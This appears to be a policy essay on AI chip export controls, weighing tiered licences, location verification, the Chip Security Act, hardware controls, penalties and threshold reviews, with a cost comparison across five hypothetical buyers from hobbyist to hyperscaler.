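
With a single limit, one extra chip can trigger every duty at once. If the limit is 100 chips and the duties cost $12,000, the 101st chip costs $42,000 instead of $30,000. This is a weaker incentive to stay under the limit than the one that keeps French firms at 49 employees, because a buyer near the limit is already spending $3 million. Waiting for approval is more likely to change the buyer's plans. A lab with a two-year grant might well prefer 100 chips now to 120 in six months.

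A better approach would use tiers, as Canada does for explosives precursors. Buyers of 100 to 1,000 H100s could file a short notice and take delivery immediately. Sellers or regulators could check the identity and purpose of buyers of 1,000 to 10,000, and only larger buyers would need prior approval. The EU's AI Act already works somewhat like this for developers, with light duties from 10^23 FLOP and heavier ones from 10^25.

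Every additional step is another rule to learn, and small firms have the fewest people to learn it. Each boundary also gives buyers another reason to split their orders. Three or four steps using the same unit and the same way of counting would probably be enough.

### Give researchers a standard licence

A standard licence lets someone qualify once and then act repeatedly. For example, a university could register its AI lab, name a person responsible for the chips, say where they will stay, and promise to report any theft or resale. It could then buy up to 500 H100s over five years without applying separately for each order. Amateur radio shows that a cheap licence of this sort can last for decades.

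A safe harbour protects people from punishment if they have followed specified steps, even if somebody later misuses the technology. Security researchers needed this kind of certainty when export rules covered the details of software flaws. A safe harbour could also protect a lab that checked its users and kept the required records if a visiting student secretly misused its cluster.

The main difficulty is deciding who counts as a researcher. Universities are easy to recognise, but a university-only licence would leave out independent researchers and people at small non-profits, much as precursor rules favour a sole trader over a hobbyist who wants the same chemical. Letting anybody call themselves a researcher would be worse, since smugglers could claim to be researchers. One compromise would be to give independent researchers a smaller allowance and raise it after a few years without problems.

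### Check where chips are

Location verification tests whether an exported chip is still roughly where its buyer said it would be. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, the chip signs the message with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long this took. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so after a round trip of *t* seconds the chip can be no further away than

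*d* = 200,000 × *t* / 2 kilometres

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is within 500 kilometres of that server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. Its owner could make the chip seem further away by delaying the signal, but could not make it seem closer without a connection faster than fibre or a copy of the chip's secret key.

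Location verification is accurate to only about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is good enough to tell Malaysia from China. A bigger limitation is that it doesn't show who is using a chip, so a Chinese company could still rent a chip in a permitted country over the internet.

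Location checks are cheap, however. Ansari cites an estimate that a software system with several dozen servers around the world would cost less than $1 million over several years. Spread over 100,000 chips, that is less than $10 each, or about 0.03% of the price of an H100.

Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require non-US "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. It estimates their location from data about the servers and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has given no start date. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia must also reportedly join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia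 tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) in the trade magazine CRN. An executive at an American reseller with a Malaysian office told Martin that honest, fully vetted customers there already faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" under the November export rule. But the executive would happily adopt the tool if it helped them get approval. This suggests a sensible bargain in which buyers who accept location checks get their licences faster. If officials add the checks without speeding up licensing, they only increase the burden on buyers.

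### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would legally require such checks for exported AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed it in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. Its later announcement about Fleet Intelligence makes the industry's objection hard to maintain, at least for software checks.

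The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) had listed three chip measures that might be included in the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach the measures. Congress still had to release the final text and pass it.

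Representative Huizenga proposed an earlier version for the House defence bill in June (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026), which gives a good idea of what the law might require. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue a final rule. The department could choose among on-site audits, signed statements that all chips are accounted for, and location signals, and could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

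The choice of method matters a lot to small buyers. If an audit costs $20,000, a lab with 64 H100s pays about $310 per chip, while a cloud company with 5,000 pays $4. Location signals cost both roughly the same per chip. Signed statements are cheap too, but under the amendment they would have to come from companies headquartered in the United States, their subsidiaries, or others the department considers reliable. American cloud companies could therefore probably submit signed statements, while some foreign competitors would have to host inspectors.

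The amendment has several features that would protect small users. It leaves out chips inside the United States and chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres, which should exempt most gaming cards. It doesn't direct the department to require a "kill switch" or any physical change to the hardware. That reduces the risk that manufacturers will disable more than the rule requires, as they did when they locked Wi-Fi routers. The department must also consider giving owners reasonable time to verify or repair a failed check before anyone has to report it. Otherwise, a lab with an unreliable internet connection could be reported for smuggling.

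The amendment doesn't specify who would pay. Nvidia has few close competitors, so it could probably recover the cost of its software through chip prices, and at $10 a chip hardly anybody would notice. Audits are expensive enough that the final rule should specify who pays for them. The department could waive the requirements if they placed an "undue burden on United States competitiveness", but there is no similar provision for burdens on small buyers.

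### What the hardware can do

Some proposals would go much further than checking location. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for controlling compute by how close they are to practical use, from ready now to speculative. These are some of the main ones:

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Ready now | Cloud billing records, on-site inspection, cutting off cloud customers, rough monitoring of electricity use |
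| Needs engineering but no basic research | Software location checks, chip registries, customer identity checks across clouds |
| Needs research and development | Meters built into chips, proof of how a model was trained, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that need several governments' cryptographic approval, chips that can't join large clusters |

Most methods that work now depend on company records and staff. A meter inside the chip could in theory replace much of that paperwork, and a small user would pay no more per chip than a large one. But Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and that it would take another four years to spread widely. A law passed in 2027 that relied on it might not work properly until sometime between 2032 and 2035.

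Off-switches would be especially risky for small users. In one design, a chip slows to 1% of its normal speed when its digital licence expires. If a renewal failed, a hyperscaler could keep engineers on hand to fix it and move its work to other machines, but a lab with a single server might lose weeks of work. Many governments would also object to another country being able to switch off their computers, so location checks look like the better choice for now.

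### Match penalties to intent and size

Intent is a better basis for leniency than size alone, because smugglers favor small companies. An exporter who makes a first honest mistake could get a warning and time to fix it, while anyone who forges documents would face the full penalty regardless of business size. Amateur radio's advisory notices and the Bureau of Industry and Security's warning letters show that regulators can already work this way.

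Size should still affect the fine for an honest mistake. The maximum civil fine for a US export violation is roughly $370,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is higher. For someone who sells a $2,000 gaming card to China, the maximum is about 185 times the value of the sale, while for Applied Materials it was twice the value. Officials would be very unlikely to demand the maximum from a hobbyist, but the seller can't be certain of that.

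A cap of 2% of annual revenue would limit the fine to $10,000 for a firm that takes in $500,000. For Applied Materials, the limit would be $568 million, more than double what the company paid. But a smuggler could run its trade through a company with almost no revenue, so the cap should apply only to unintentional violations, and the government should always be able to take the profit from an illegal sale.

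### Review thresholds on a fixed schedule

Thresholds go out of date, and laws differ in how they provide for updates. The EU can change the AI Act's thresholds, but Ansari points out that the act has no automatic formula for updating them. He cites a recommendation to raise the 10^25 threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. California's SB 53 requires officials to recommend updates to its definitions every year.

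A fixed schedule is no help unless lawmakers also decide what the threshold is for. If it should cover only the largest projects, it has to rise with them. The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, so after three years a threshold of 10^26 would become

10^26 × 5^3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP

If a compute threshold is meant to cover every model as capable as today's, it has to fall as training becomes more efficient, to about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP after three years at the central estimate. That would cover some university labs, whereas the threshold set for the other purpose would be 27,000 times higher and spare almost everyone. The purpose of the threshold therefore largely decides who bears the burden.

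Reviewing thresholds every two years, with changes taking effect six months later, would give small firms time to learn each new version. Officials would still need an emergency power to respond to sudden advances.

Each review should include a public breakdown of who bears the costs. Hobbyists could argue effectively against the first version of Remote ID partly because the FAA had estimated what they would pay. Huizenga's amendment calls for an analysis of costs, but doesn't require separate figures for small buyers. Suppliers could also report how many orders they refuse, grouped by order size. These numbers would show lost access that nobody currently counts. Officials would have to keep some details secret, though, so smugglers couldn't learn which suppliers ask the fewest questions.

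### Pay for compliance or provide public compute

Governments could also reduce the burden by paying for small firms' checks or running public computers that researchers use for free. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, which gives researchers access to computing power and other tools, some of them donated by companies. Britain has built Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips.

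The two kinds of help differ enormously in cost. Renting 64 H100s for a year at $2 an hour costs

64 × 8,760 × $2 ≈ $1.1 million

Providing public compute to 100 labs would cost about $112 million, while paying each lab $2,500 towards its licence paperwork would cost $250,000. Public compute is therefore a very expensive way to compensate labs for compliance costs. It makes more sense where a rule has taken away access, or where a government wants more academic research anyway.

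A public cluster could also make oversight easier, since one operator can check all its users and the chips never leave the building. But officials decide who gets time on it. They may favour well-known universities or fashionable projects, and a researcher whose work embarrasses the government might reasonably worry about depending on it. A public cluster also doesn't help a foreign university that can't import chips, unless the country running it lets the university's researchers use it.

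### Five safeguards from 2024

Several of these ideas appeared in a list of five safeguards that Sastry and colleagues published in February 2024. They were worried that badly designed controls would threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power. Several of them worked at OpenAI, but their proposal to leave out small-scale compute would, if anything, help OpenAI's smaller competitors. Governments have since adopted the safeguards unevenly, often perhaps for reasons of their own:

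| Safeguard | What governments have adopted |
|---|---|
| Leave out small-scale AI compute and computing unrelated to AI | Mostly adopted in laws on AI developers, but not in the US licence rule for chips sent to five countries |
| Develop and use technology that protects privacy | Little so far; current rules mostly rely on customer checks and records |
| Control compute only for risks that justify acting before any harm occurs | Partly adopted; American state laws concentrate on catastrophic risks |
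| Revisit the list of controlled technology periodically | California has annual reviews; US chip rules change often but on no fixed schedule |
| Give every control substantive and procedural protections | Weak in US export rules, which are exempt from the usual public-comment procedure and most court review |

The exemption for small-scale compute has made the most difference to small actors. The lack of procedural protections matters more for chip exports, where small buyers have little chance to object before a rule takes effect. Huizenga's amendment would require public consultation on the location rules but would keep export law's existing exemption from most court review.

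### Two designs compared

We compare a flat licence that every buyer needs with an upstream design that exempts small quantities, using the same five actors that illustrated today's rules: the hobbyist, university lab, start-up, Malaysian cloud firm and US hyperscaler. All the costs are assumptions for the first year, and different figures would change the results.

- A gaming card costs $2,000 and an H100 costs $30,000, or $2 an hour to rent. An hour of office work costs $50.
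- Under the flat licence, everybody who buys or rents AI chips needs one licence for each order of up to 1,000 chips. It costs $500 plus 40 hours of work, or $2,500 in total.
- Under the upstream design, gaming cards are exempt. So is anyone who buys up to 100 H100s a year or rents up to 100 at a time, apart from a basic identity check. The check costs $150, including an hour of the buyer's time.
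- Larger customers pay $12,000 for a full check, which includes $10,000 passed on by the supplier and 40 hours of their own work.
- Cloud companies also pay $250,000 for a system to check their own customers and $50 per chip for record-keeping.

| Actor | Spending on compute | Flat licence | Upstream design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist, one gaming card | $2,000 | $2,500 (125%) | $0 |
| University lab, 64 H100s | $1.9 million | $2,500 (0.13%) | $150 (0.008%) |
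| Start-up, 1,000 rented H100s | $17.5 million | $2,500 (0.014%) | $12,000 (0.07%) |
| Malaysian cloud firm, 5,000 H100s | $150 million | $12,500 (0.008%) | $512,000 (0.34%) |
| US hyperscaler, 100,000 H100s | $3 billion | $250,000 (0.008%) | $5.3 million (0.18%) |

The flat licence more than doubles the cost of the hobbyist's card, so most hobbyists would give up or ignore the rule. Yet it would cost the five actors together $270,000, against $5.8 million under the upstream design. With these figures, the upstream design costs less overall only once there are about 2,200 more hobbyists for each such group of five, and there are surely far more than that. A million hobbyists would spend $2.5 billion on flat licences, and if each application took an official two hours, the government would need about 1,100 full-time staff to read them.

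The Malaysian cloud firm pays the largest share of its spending under the upstream design. It is too big for the exemption, but it must spread the cost of its checking system over only a twentieth as many chips as the hyperscaler has. If it could buy a shared system for $50,000, its total cost would fall to $312,000, or 0.21% of its spending, close to the hyperscaler's share.

Even without a shared system, the firm might prefer the upstream design if it avoided a queue for licences. The upstream design costs the firm about $500,000 more than the flat licence, or three days' revenue if it rents out 70% of its chips. A three-month wait for all 5,000 chips would delay about $15 million in revenue. The hyperscaler could face the same queue, but it plans its data centres years ahead and can apply early.

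The exemption also has to be set at the right level. If it covered only 50 H100s, the university lab would need the full $12,000 check. That is 0.6% of its spending, a larger share than anyone else would pay under the upstream design. A standard $500 research licence would reduce this to 0.03%.

Cloud companies may also pass on their own costs, which come to about $53 per chip for the hyperscaler and about $102 for the Malaysian firm. If they passed on everything, the start-up would pay an extra $53,000 a year to rent from the hyperscaler or $102,000 from the Malaysian firm. Both are under 1% of its bill, but the difference gives it a small reason to choose the hyperscaler.

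Refusals are most likely just above the exemption. A customer that needs 101 H100s for one month pays about $147,000 in rent. Checking the customer costs the supplier $10,000, or 7% of the bill, and some suppliers would rather turn the customer away. Counting chip-hours instead of chips would solve this problem, because the customer uses only about 8% of what 100 chips provide in a year.
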